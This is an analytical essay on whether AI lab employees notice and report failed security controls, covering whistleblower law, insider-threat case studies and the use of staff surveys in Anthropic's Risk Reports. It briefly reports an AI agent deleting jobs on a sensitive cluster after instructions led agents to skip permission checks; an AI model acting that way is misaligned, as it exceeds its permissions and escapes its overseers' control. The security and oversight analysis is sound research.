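The engineer's report is unusually strong because Anthropic had publicly listed the control that failed. If the engineer had instead found a weakness in an unlisted control, and only the privileged insiders excluded from ASL-3 could exploit it, the company could truthfully say it had never promised to fix it. The weakness would not count as noncompliance under the RSP, so the noncompliance channel would not cover it. California's general whistleblower law might not protect the engineer for reporting it either, because there might be no legal violation.

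California's SB 53 helps only a little. A large developer must describe in its framework how it protects "unreleased model weights" against "internal or external parties", so it can't leave out insiders altogether. But the law sets no minimum level of protection. A company could describe weak protections against insiders, follow them and still comply.

A covered employee could still report the weakness as a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That work includes storing models, so bad security can count. But the incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits certain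 crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

An engineer would therefore have to connect the weakness to a theft, the theft to one of these uses, and the use to a disaster of the required size. Weapons are the most plausible connection. LawAI notes that the definition excludes cyberattacks of any scale that a person directs the model to commit. If a criminal gang stole a model and used it to shut down a country's hospitals, the disaster could fall outside the definition because the gang directed the model.

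A lab might not have to tell the state that its model weights were stolen. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If nobody was hurt, an employee who reported that the lab had kept quiet about the theft would not be reporting a violation of SB 53, though a later statement by the lab that its weights were secure might be one.

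An engineer's protection may depend on which of a company's offices employs them. LawAI considers New York's general whistleblower law broader than California's, because it covers contractors and dangers that aren't illegal, even if they threaten only one person. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has also inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

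### Reporting to the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. An engineer can therefore report that a defence is inadequate even if the company never said anything false about it. "Adequate" is vague, but a regulator, not the company, decides what it means.

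The EU also published a voluntary code of practice in 2025 to help companies comply, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Signatories have to define which attackers their security should stop, including insiders. A weakness that falls outside Anthropic's ASL-3 claim might therefore still matter to EU regulators.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose models can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously and in any official EU language. The tool is encrypted, and the office can use it to send questions and updates to people who report anonymously, which it couldn't do if they sent an anonymous letter.

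Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff if they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Authorities must also give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. An employer that punishes someone who reported must prove that it had another reason.

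The directive would be most useful to an engineer at a lab's office in Dublin or Munich. The San Francisco engineer could probably use the reporting tool too, but would need advice on whether any European court could do much about a dismissal in California. The AI Office can investigate only breaches of EU law, so the engineer would have to explain both why the Risk Report was wrong and why the missing approvals made the protection inadequate.

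### US federal law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies, only separate laws for particular subjects, and AI security is not yet one of them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. It is unclear whether current federal law would have protected that employee.

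Securities laws can fill part of the gap. Someone who reports a suspected securities violation to the SEC is protected against retaliation, and can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. The engineer could use this route if Anthropic had repeated the false claim to investors. But a false statement about security is not necessarily securities fraud, as the SolarWinds case showed, and Attaullah Baig's suit against Meta has so far faced difficulty over whether the law covers what he reported.

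The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover the engineer's case much better. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring them to identify a violation of law. As introduced, it would also protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone obtain advanced AI technology by theft or other means. The engineer could then report the missing approvals without proving that they contradicted a public claim or that the claim covered insiders.

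Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current proposals, though they want Congress to close several gaps. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. All of these were still proposals in August, and none is known to have become law by early December.

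If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and have promised to investigate AI companies. The new majorities may help the bill, which has sponsors from both parties, but they don't protect anyone who speaks up now.

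SB 53 protects the engineer in San Francisco for now, but Congress could also weaken existing protections by overriding state AI laws. The California Legislature wrote SB 53 to give way to federal law where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that technology companies have lost a fight in the Senate over such an override.

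### Confidentiality agreements

AI lab employees usually sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to disclose the company's information. This would stop the engineer from publishing the access log. Some companies have also used non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company even if it reveals nothing secret, and could stop the engineer from saying that Anthropic's security claim was false.

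In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the demand after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because many of the dangers they feared were not illegal.

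Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its RSP not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. The promise does not release anyone from confidentiality, so an engineer could say publicly that the August report was wrong but still be unable to show why.

Companies cannot use these agreements to block every report. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the appropriate people in the company. An SEC rule also bars companies from obstructing reports to the SEC. US trade secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer can therefore describe the missing approvals to a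 lawyer before deciding where to report them, and this is probably the safest first step outside the company.

None of these exceptions clearly covers a journalist. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent, and that its reference to a "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The EU directive does protect people who go public if they first reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. It also protects them if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that an authority would probably fail to act or expose them to retaliation.

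### The press and public resignation

Publicity can achieve things that an internal report can't. OpenAI changed its exit terms when the press wrote about them, and the public learned of its 2023 breach only from a newspaper. In September 2026 a researcher resigned publicly from Anthropic with a warning about existential risk from AI, and the resignation went viral. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He may have had other reasons for writing it, but few reports to a hotline get as much attention as the resignation did.

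A warning about AI in general is easier to make in public than one about a particular security control. The researcher could argue from widely known facts, and readers could judge for themselves. The engineer's case depends on a log that readers can't see. If the engineer published it, the company could sue or fire the engineer, and a thief might learn about the unapproved access before the company closed it. If the engineer left out the details, Anthropic could deny the accusation and the public couldn't tell who was right.

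Resignation also ends the engineer's access. An engineer who stays can see whether the approvals start working and whether the next Risk Report still lists the control. One who resigns can still report to the Attorney General or the AI Office, and a dated account of the internal report and the company's reply will probably make that report more useful.

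## Do staff notice weak security, and do they speak up?

A reporting channel helps only if employees notice that a control has failed and report it. The security team gets no report whether staff miss the failure or stay silent about it, but the remedies differ. Staff who miss problems need better alarms, clearer rules or wider access to records. If they notice problems but don't speak up, the company has to make reporting safer and act on what people tell it.

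### A company that used its staff as a detector

The best evidence that ordinary employees can detect attacks comes from research on phishing, in which attackers send emails to trick people into revealing passwords or running harmful software. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,773 employees of a large logistics, finance and transport company for 15 months. The company sent them simulated phishing emails during their normal work and gave them a button for reporting anything suspicious.

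Staff reported the simulated phishing emails quickly, with about 10% of reports arriving within five minutes of delivery and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimated that if an attacker targeted 100 people at a similar company, between 8 and 25 would report the email, at least one of them probably within five minutes. In the last five months of the study, staff also reported 918 real phishing emails. By looking for similar messages, the researchers found 252 larger campaigns that these reports could have exposed early.

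Individual employees did much worse. People who used computers frequently and for varied tasks reported 22% of the simulated emails they received, and people who worked only with specialised software reported 7.6%. The group succeeded because an attacker usually sends the same email to many people. If each recipient independently has a 22% chance of reporting an email, the chance that at least one person reports it rises from 22% with one recipient to 92% with ten.

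Often only a few people at an AI lab are in a position to notice weak security, as with a phishing email sent to one person. Perhaps three people can see that an automated account skips an approval, and they have no button for reporting it. Reporting a missing approval may also embarrass a colleague, whereas a phishing email comes from a stranger. Lain and colleagues were unsure whether their results would apply to software companies. They also measured reporting rather than noticing, so an employee who recognised an email as fake and deleted it counted the same as one who never realised it was fake.

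Some of their other results are encouraging for a lab that wants more reports. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate for the whole 15 months, and those who heard that they had been right later reported more. False alarms created little work. About half of the 7,191 reports of emails from outside the exercise were about harmless messages, but software sorted most of the reports, and people had to decide only about 1.5 cases a day.

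The company's training page, shown to employees who fell for a simulated phishing email, made them more likely to fall for later ones. Of those who answered a questionnaire and remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe. The researchers suggested that a false sense of security might explain the result. An announcement that model weights are "highly protected" might make a lab's own staff less watchful in the same way, but nobody appears to have tested this.

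### Eleven months without a filter

A fault can last a long time if it also removes the signs that would reveal it. From May 2025 to April 2026, one setting turned off both Anthropic's filters against biological misuse and the filters' records. This affected about 133 million exchanges on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the setting was intended only for internal use. The filters don't protect the weights from theft, but the failure is one of the best-documented cases of an AI lab's staff not noticing that a control had stopped working.

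The lack of flags might have been a clue if someone had known how many to expect. Anthropic later had one of its models search everything people had typed during those months, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about nine per million exchanges or more than 100 a month. The original filters might have flagged more or fewer, but anyone who kept a separate count for these platforms would have found a month with no flags odd. In a company-wide total, flags from other traffic could easily have hidden the gap.

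Some people probably saw the fault without recognising it. Of the 1,197 transcripts, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately ask for dangerous material. Some of these testers presumably noticed that no filter interrupted them, and could reasonably have assumed that somebody had switched the filters off for the exercise. This is conjecture, since Anthropic has not said what they thought, but it illustrates that people need to know what a control should do before they can tell that it is failing.

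Staff read the remaining 62 transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that it probably has more problems of this kind than it had assumed. Its February 2026 Risk Report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so an employee comparing that report with daily practice would have had nothing to check on this point. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also learned only from an outside tip that contractors had obtained a key to its models.

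### How a fault becomes normal

People can also see a fault every day and stop thinking of it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping. From 1981, engineers found that the gas had damaged seals on some flights, which the design did not allow for. They investigated, decided that the damage was tolerable and documented their reasons. Each safe return seemed to confirm the decision, and they came to accept worse damage. On an unusually cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

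By Vaughan's account, the engineers noticed the damage, discussed it and mostly followed their organisation's rules, but their idea of what was normal gradually changed. On the evening before the launch, several engineers at the company that built the boosters argued against flying in the cold. They had little data from cold launches, couldn't prove that the seals would fail, and lost the argument.

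Two-party approval at an AI lab could weaken in the same way. Suppose a team exempts one automated job so an urgent training run can finish. Nobody steals anything, so the exemption stays, and a second team copies it. A year later, new engineers learn that automated jobs don't need approval, as if that had always been the rule. Something similar may have happened before an AI agent deleted jobs on a sensitive Anthropic cluster. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, nobody had revisited the old instructions that led agents to skip permission checks.

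An engineer's sense that everything looks normal is therefore weak evidence that a control works. A better check is to compare what staff do with the written description of the control, and to ask new staff what surprised them, since they have had less time to get used to the exceptions.

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws lessons from failures at nuclear sites, banks, armies and intelligence agencies. One lesson is that managers should not assume people follow security rules, and the nuclear industry provides some extreme examples. At a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited, staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday, because work in the building next door kept setting it off. At another Russian site, staff left a security door propped open on the day American auditors came to photograph it.

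In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four layers of fencing at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores enough weapons-grade uranium for thousands of bombs. Guards noticed the several alarms they set off, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras needed to check them had been broken for months. Guards inside the building also heard the protesters hammering on the wall, but they had become used to harmless explanations for alarms and noise, and assumed it was construction work.

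A test can't correct such habits if the people taking it can rig it. A US government inspector found in 2004 that managers at Y-12's security contractor had told guards, up to three weeks ahead, which buildings the mock attackers would target. The guards scored "outstanding", and the contractor's force received $2.2 million in bonuses. Many guards must have known about the cheating, and they had a financial reason to keep quiet.

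Bunn and Sagan blame bad rules as well as staff. They cite one expert's estimate that at least 30% of security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful, and they argue that people who meet senseless rules start to ignore useful ones too. The 30% figure is an informed guess. Their cases are selected failures, which show how rule-breaking can lead to disaster but not how common it is.

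### Warning signs and the theft at Google

Bunn and Sagan also warn that colleagues may not report even obvious signs of danger. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none reported him. In 2010, authorities in Yemen arrested him over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda.

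Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97% of whom had already worried supervisors or colleagues. This doesn't show that the attacks were easy to foresee, because the researchers started with known saboteurs, and many people who worry their colleagues never harm anyone.

The best-known theft by an AI company's employee went undiscovered for more than a year and a half. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied over 2,000 pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology between May 2022 and April 2023, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Meanwhile, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. The secrets concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights.

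According to the indictment, Google's security staff questioned Ding in early December 2023 about some later uploads, and he reassured them. They discovered the earlier copying only at the end of that month, after the company learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own firm. Prosecutors also said a colleague helped make it look as though Ding was at the office when he was in China. The colleague may have seen this as a harmless favour.

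A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. In August a judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld his conviction for stealing trade secrets. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

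If a disorganised thief could go undiscovered for so long at a company with Google's resources, a year without a known theft at another lab is not very reassuring. The case provides much less evidence about whether staff speak up, because nobody has shown that Ding's colleagues saw him copying files, and they may have had no way to see it.

### Why people keep quiet

Research suggests that employees often keep concerns from their bosses, and that fear of dismissal is only one reason. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from several industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% had felt unable, at least once, to raise an important concern with a boss. Many feared that people would see them as troublemakers. Others didn't want to damage a relationship or thought that speaking up would change nothing. The sample was small,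 and someone who kept quiet once may have spoken up on many other occasions, so we can't tell from the study what share of problems go unreported.

People also follow unwritten rules about when it is acceptable to speak. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson identified several, such as not going over the boss's head and not raising a problem without solid data or a solution. The rule about solid data is a particular obstacle in security, because an engineer who sees one small part of the system may wait for proof that only the security team could provide.

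People can be less likely to speak up when others are present. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When students sat in threes, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. If the three had acted independently, at least one would have reported it in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). They apparently saw nobody else react and concluded that nothing was wrong. In the phishing study, by contrast, people decided alone at their own screens. A lab could therefore ask engineers privately about a suspected fault before discussing it in a meeting.

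### Andrew Harris and Microsoft

Some employees speak up without success. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported in June 2024 that Andrew Harris, a security specialist at Microsoft, had found a serious flaw in 2016 in a product that let customers' employees log in once and then use many programs. An attacker who had broken into the server running this product could pose as any employee and read the customer's data in the cloud. Harris said he spent several years pressing the company to address the flaw.

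By Harris's account, Microsoft's security response team answered that an attacker would already need control of the customer's server, so the flaw did not cross a "security boundary". Harris proposed a temporary measure that would make logging in less convenient. He said that product managers objected, partly because a public warning could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a large government contract. He left in August 2020. Within months, the public learned that the hackers behind the SolarWinds attack, whom the US government linked to Russia, had used the same weakness to access data in the cloud.

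Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings and said its assessment of the flaw had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. Harris was right that attackers could use the weakness, and researchers at another company had publicly described the technique in 2017. It is less clear whether Microsoft's decision was unreasonable at the time, because the attack required an earlier break-in. Harris's claims about the company's commercial motives rest largely on his own account of internal conversations.

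The disagreement resembles the one over Anthropic's exclusion of privileged insiders. Microsoft's security team could accept everything Harris said about the flaw and still give it a lower priority, because exploiting it required an attacker to be inside already. The case also shows that outsiders can infer little from silence. Until 2024, the public could not tell whether Microsoft's staff had missed the danger or had been warning about it for years.

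### Shares, loyalty and visas

AI lab employees may have stronger reasons than most to stay quiet. Evidence from other industries supports some of these reasons, but no known study has measured how they affect whether staff report security problems at AI labs.

Of the possible reasons staff stay silent, owning shares in their employer has the best evidence. In a 2016 study, the accounting researchers Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found that companies granted more stock options to ordinary employees while misreporting their finances. Among the companies that misreported, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations. This is consistent with the options discouraging employees from speaking up, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI's former exit terms are more direct evidence that a lab has used equity to discourage public criticism.

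Shares may also discourage staff from reporting a weak control to their own security team, but this is conjecture. They could instead encourage staff to report it, since a theft of weights might make the shares worth much less. An engineer with a large holding might want the fault fixed and want just as much that nobody outside hears about it.

In a 2013 study by Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young, people who had just written about the importance of fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing than people who had written about loyalty. Participants said what they would do and didn't have to risk a job. At an AI lab, loyalty may extend to the company's mission. Someone who believes their employer is the most careful developer might worry that criticism would help a less careful one, which is plausible but again conjecture.

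Bunn and Sagan add that loyalty can also affect what people notice. Organisations that regard their staff as a carefully chosen elite tend to assume that only other organisations have disloyal insiders. In 1984, two Sikh bodyguards killed Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, after she ordered an attack on Sikh separatists. She had kept her Sikh guards close to her after the attack, although officials had suggested moving them to the outer perimeter.

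Visa status gives some employees more to lose. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. This probably affects how willing people are to annoy an employer, but we have no data on whether visa holders report fewer security problems or avoid only the reports most likely to cause conflict.

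### Compartments against visibility

Dividing a lab's systems and information into compartments limits what someone like Ding could copy, but it also means each engineer, who already sees only a small part of the lab, sees even less.

The loss can be larger than it seems, because some faults are visible only to someone who combines facts from different compartments. One team may know that an automated account can read the weights, and another may know that the approval system ignores such accounts, but neither fact is alarming alone. Suppose a company has ten compartments and a fault is equally likely to involve any two of them. An engineer with access to five compartments can see both halves of only 10 of the 45 possible pairs, so half of the access reveals about 22% of these faults.

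The US Army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, after years of voicing support for suicide bombers. Bunn and Sagan describe how restrictions on sharing information contributed to the failure to stop him. One FBI-led office had found his messages to a foreign terrorist, and another was responsible for investigating him. Neither followed his later messages, because each thought the other was doing so.

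Anthropic had a milder failure of the same sort when it accidentally trained on transcripts that its misconfigured filters should have removed. The August Risk Report, as quoted by thezvi, attributes this partly to "failures of communication between different Anthropic teams". Anthropic noticed the error only while investigating a recent model's behaviour.

A lab can reduce this conflict by letting reviewers check how a control is working without giving them access to what it protects. A reviewer can see how many requests each system received, and how many had an approver, without opening a weight file. A few reviewers could see this for all the compartments without being able to copy anything. But a complete picture of a company's defences would be valuable to a thief, so Bunn and Sagan recommend especially close checks on the people who have one. Compartments would still limit what most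 staff can notice, but a lab that wants them to report problems could at least tell each team which other teams' controls it relies on.

### When curiosity looks like theft

Companies increasingly monitor employees for signs that someone may steal or sabotage something. INSA, a US association for intelligence and national security professionals, describes a shift in this monitoring from fixed rules and manual log reviews towards AI. Anthropic aims to have AI searching its development records for such signs by 1 January 2027.

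An engineer checking whether the company's security claims are true may behave in ways that a system for detecting insider threats would flag. The engineer might read access logs that have little to do with the week's work, look up who can approve requests, or ask another team about its alarms. A thief preparing to steal the model weights might do the same. The suspicion has some basis. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia while working at the FBI, searched the bureau's records for his own name to find out whether it was investigating him.

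But honest people will usually far outnumber thieves. Suppose that 5 of a company's 5,000 employees are planning a theft and all 5 look at security records in an unusual way. If only 2% of the others do so out of curiosity or concern, that adds about 100 people. The system would flag about 105 employees, and about 95% of them would be innocent.

How the company treats those 100 people will affect how many look next year. A friendly question from the security team might encourage them, but a formal investigation or a note to their manager would discourage their colleagues from looking. Some evidence from outside the workplace suggests that people avoid sensitive subjects when they think someone is watching. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. It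 is unknown whether AI lab staff react the same way.

A lab could let employees tell the security team in advance that they intend to look at a control, and why. The team would still record what the employees did, since a thief could use the same procedure as cover, but an honest engineer would have an explanation on file. The lab could also put different people in charge of investigating suspicious staff and receiving reports of weak controls. Otherwise an engineer may have to report a fault to the team that is deciding whether to investigate them. Anthropic's 2024 plans for an insider-threat programme included incentives for reporting risks, so the company has recognised that such a programme depends on employees' help. It hasn't said publicly how the incentives work.

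### Measuring security culture

Nuclear operators have tried to measure whether their staff take security seriously. In 2017, the International Atomic Energy Agency published guidance on how a nuclear site can assess its own security culture. A team from the site surveys staff, interviews some of them, observes how people work and reviews documents. The table gives examples of what a team might find at an AI lab using the three main methods.

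| Method | What it involves | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Staff anonymously rate statements such as "I would report a colleague who broke a security rule" | Differences between departments, or between managers and their staff | People who give the answer they think management wants |
| Interview | Assessors ask a smaller group to explain their views and give examples | Why people ignore a rule or don't report a fault | Problems that people won't discuss with a colleague |
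| Observation | Assessors watch daily work, such as how staff treat a visitor without a badge | Gaps between what people say and what they do | Behaviour that changes when someone is watching, and most of what happens on a computer |

The methods are most useful together. If 90% of staff say they would report a suspicious email but only 20% report a simulated one, the survey has measured intentions rather than actions. A site can also repeat the assessment every few years to see whether a change in training or management has helped. Comparisons between sites are less reliable, because staff at a complacent site may rate themselves higher than staff at a demanding one.

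It is unclear how well the results predict performance. The closest evidence is about preventing accidents, not attacks. Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes reported in 2014 that US nuclear power plants with better scores on a safety culture survey tended to have better safety records at the time of the survey. The relationships were modest, and the evidence about later performance was less clear. A recent accident or bad inspection could also lower staff's opinion of their plant, so the scores may partly reflect its record.

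No comparable public study of security culture appears to exist, partly because serious attacks are too rare to show a clear difference between sites. Suppose 50 sites with a poor culture each have a 1% chance of a serious breach every year, and 50 sites with a good culture each have half that chance. Over ten years, we would expect about five breaches in the first group and two or three in the second, a difference that could easily be due to luck. Researchers could compare survey scores with the results of mock attacks instead of real breaches, as long as nobody warned the guards beforehand.

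No AI lab is known to have published an assessment of this kind. A lab could run one by borrowing the phishing study's method and planting a harmless fault, with management's permission. For example, it could let a dummy file in a restricted system open without the usual approval, count how many people reported the fault, and then ask everyone who had opened the file whether they had noticed anything. If 30 people opened it, 12 said they had noticed and 3 had reported it, then 40% had noticed and a quarter of those had spoken up. Some people would probably claim to have noticed when they hadn't, so the true share who noticed might be lower. But the lab would have a rough idea of whether to work first on helping staff notice faults or on persuading them to report what they notice.

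## How can what staff know become evidence for outsiders?

A lab's employees may know whether a security claim is true but have no way to show it. Outsiders often know only that no employee has publicly objected. This silence supports the claim only if employees could see a problem, could speak about it without serious harm to themselves, and were asked.

An invented example shows how much the conditions matter. Of 1,000 security claims, 600 are true and 400 are false, and staff never object to a true one. At least one employee notices the problem in 320 of the false claims, but only 32 of these problems become public, because staff fear for their jobs or assume that a colleague has reported them. Outsiders hear no objection to the other 968 claims, of which 600 are true, so silence raises the chance that a claim is true only from 60% to 62%. If somebody the employees trusted had asked them,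 and three-quarters of the problems they had noticed became public, 760 claims would draw no objection and silence would raise the chance to 79%. If no employee could have noticed a problem, silence would not be evidence that a claim is true, no matter how many employees stayed silent.

### Two hundred readers

Anthropic's current policy lets many employees check the company's public statements against its private ones. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic shares the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all staff who hold regular clearance. The 200 can compare the unredacted report with the public one and see what is missing. Anthropic writes that these employees "will be in a position to raise concerns" if the redactions keep the public from judging its conclusions.

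The 200 people who receive the final text can object to it, but Anthropic doesn't promise to ask each of them whether the public version misleads. Anthropic does ask for internal feedback on weak methods and missing evidence before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, but the people who comment then may not be the same 200.

The chief executive and the officer would see an objection made at that stage before they decide, and would then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Anthropic doesn't promise to publish such feedback or say how many people objected. If it confirms a breach of the policy that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board and "may" tell the public. Outsiders who hear nothing can't tell whether everyone was satisfied or the board heard an objection and disagreed with it.

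The 200 can also check a report's wording more easily than its facts. If both versions state that access to model weights needs a second person's approval, a reader who works on public policy can confirm only that the versions agree. Anthropic doesn't specify which jobs the 200 must hold, so outsiders don't know how many of them work with the systems that store the weights.

The August 2026 report is a small test of what employees' silence means. Brinsa reported that the company expressed more confidence in the public version than in the private one that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. At least 200 employees should have had both versions, but none is known to have objected publicly before METR pointed out the difference in November. Some may have objected internally, and others may have thought the public wording was fair. Either way, an outsider who took their silence as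 approval would have trusted that wording more than the private report justified.

If nobody objects, an outsider can reasonably infer that the public report doesn't flatly contradict the private one, since at least one of the 200 would probably have objected to a blatant lie. Silence is much weaker evidence that the public report gives the right impression, and weaker still that the defences work.

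Anthropic could give outsiders more information with little extra work. It could ask everyone who receives the internal version of a report whether the public version would give readers a wrong idea of the risk, then publish how many people it asked, how many answered and how many said yes. Some people would say yes by mistake. If each of 200 readers had a 2% chance of doing so, even a fair report would draw about four objections. Anthropic could publish its replies to the objections, and outsiders could compare the number of objections with those for earlier reports.

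Anthropic could also give the unredacted report to more people. Before July 2026, its policy required sharing the report with all regular-clearance staff. It narrowed the group because some information was sensitive enough to need more compartmentalization, especially as the company grew. The worry about leaks is reasonable, because if each reader had a one in a thousand chance of leaking a report, the chance of a leak would be 18% with 200 readers and 86% with 2,000. But 200 well-chosen readers would be more useful for checking a security claim than 2,000 who never work with the weights, so the company should at least say which departments the readers come from.

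### What was wrong with Anthropic's survey

Anthropic has already used a staff survey as evidence in a Risk Report, though not about security. In February 2026 it argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate AI research. The model had become too good for most of Anthropic's standard tests, so the company relied mainly on survey answers from 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

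The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring option was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% had to choose the same answer. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, the risk could have been substantial.

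Five of the 16 at first gave less reassuring answers. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think that the company had pressed people hard. But Anthropic followed up with these people because their answers implied a higher risk, and a follow-up of this kind can reduce the number of worrying answers but can hardly increase it.

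One of the five participants never directly answered the question, even then. Anthropic still reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing response as a "no", and expected Anthropic to correct the report. The miscount was small, but outsiders make the same mistake when they treat an employee's silence as agreement.

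The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey's title included the name of the threshold, staff read in the first lines that the company would use the survey to help rule the threshold in or out, and the table with the main question described the abilities as ones "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems. It was more concerned about the coarse answers and about whether people can judge how AI affects their work at all. In METR's own 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

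METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research.

### A better survey

A survey about security could avoid the problem of poor forecasts by asking people what they have seen. For example, it could ask, "In the past three months, have you seen a person or program read model weights without a second person's approval?" This question has a factual answer that an auditor could check against the logs, whereas "Are our weights secure?" invites a guess. The table applies METR's criticisms to a survey of this kind. The suggestions in the last column are not METR's.

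| Anthropic's survey | What METR recommended | What a security survey could do |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer was "below 50%" | Offer "below 1%", or let people give any percentage | Ask about events, and offer "my work would not show me this" as an answer |
| 16 people answered | Ask more people | Ask everyone who can reach the weight systems, and publish how many answered |
| The wording hinted at the expected result | Use neutral wording | Have an outsider write the questions, and publish them |
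| The report said little about participants' experience with the model | Describe what access they had and for how long | Publish the number of answers from each kind of job |
| The company followed up on worrying answers | Nothing specific, though METR noted the possible bias | Have an outsider check the logs, including for some controls that nobody complained about |

The most important survey option is "my work would not show me this", because it separates employees who looked and found nothing from those who could not have looked. If 180 of 200 employees choose it, only the other 20 responses can count as evidence about the claim.

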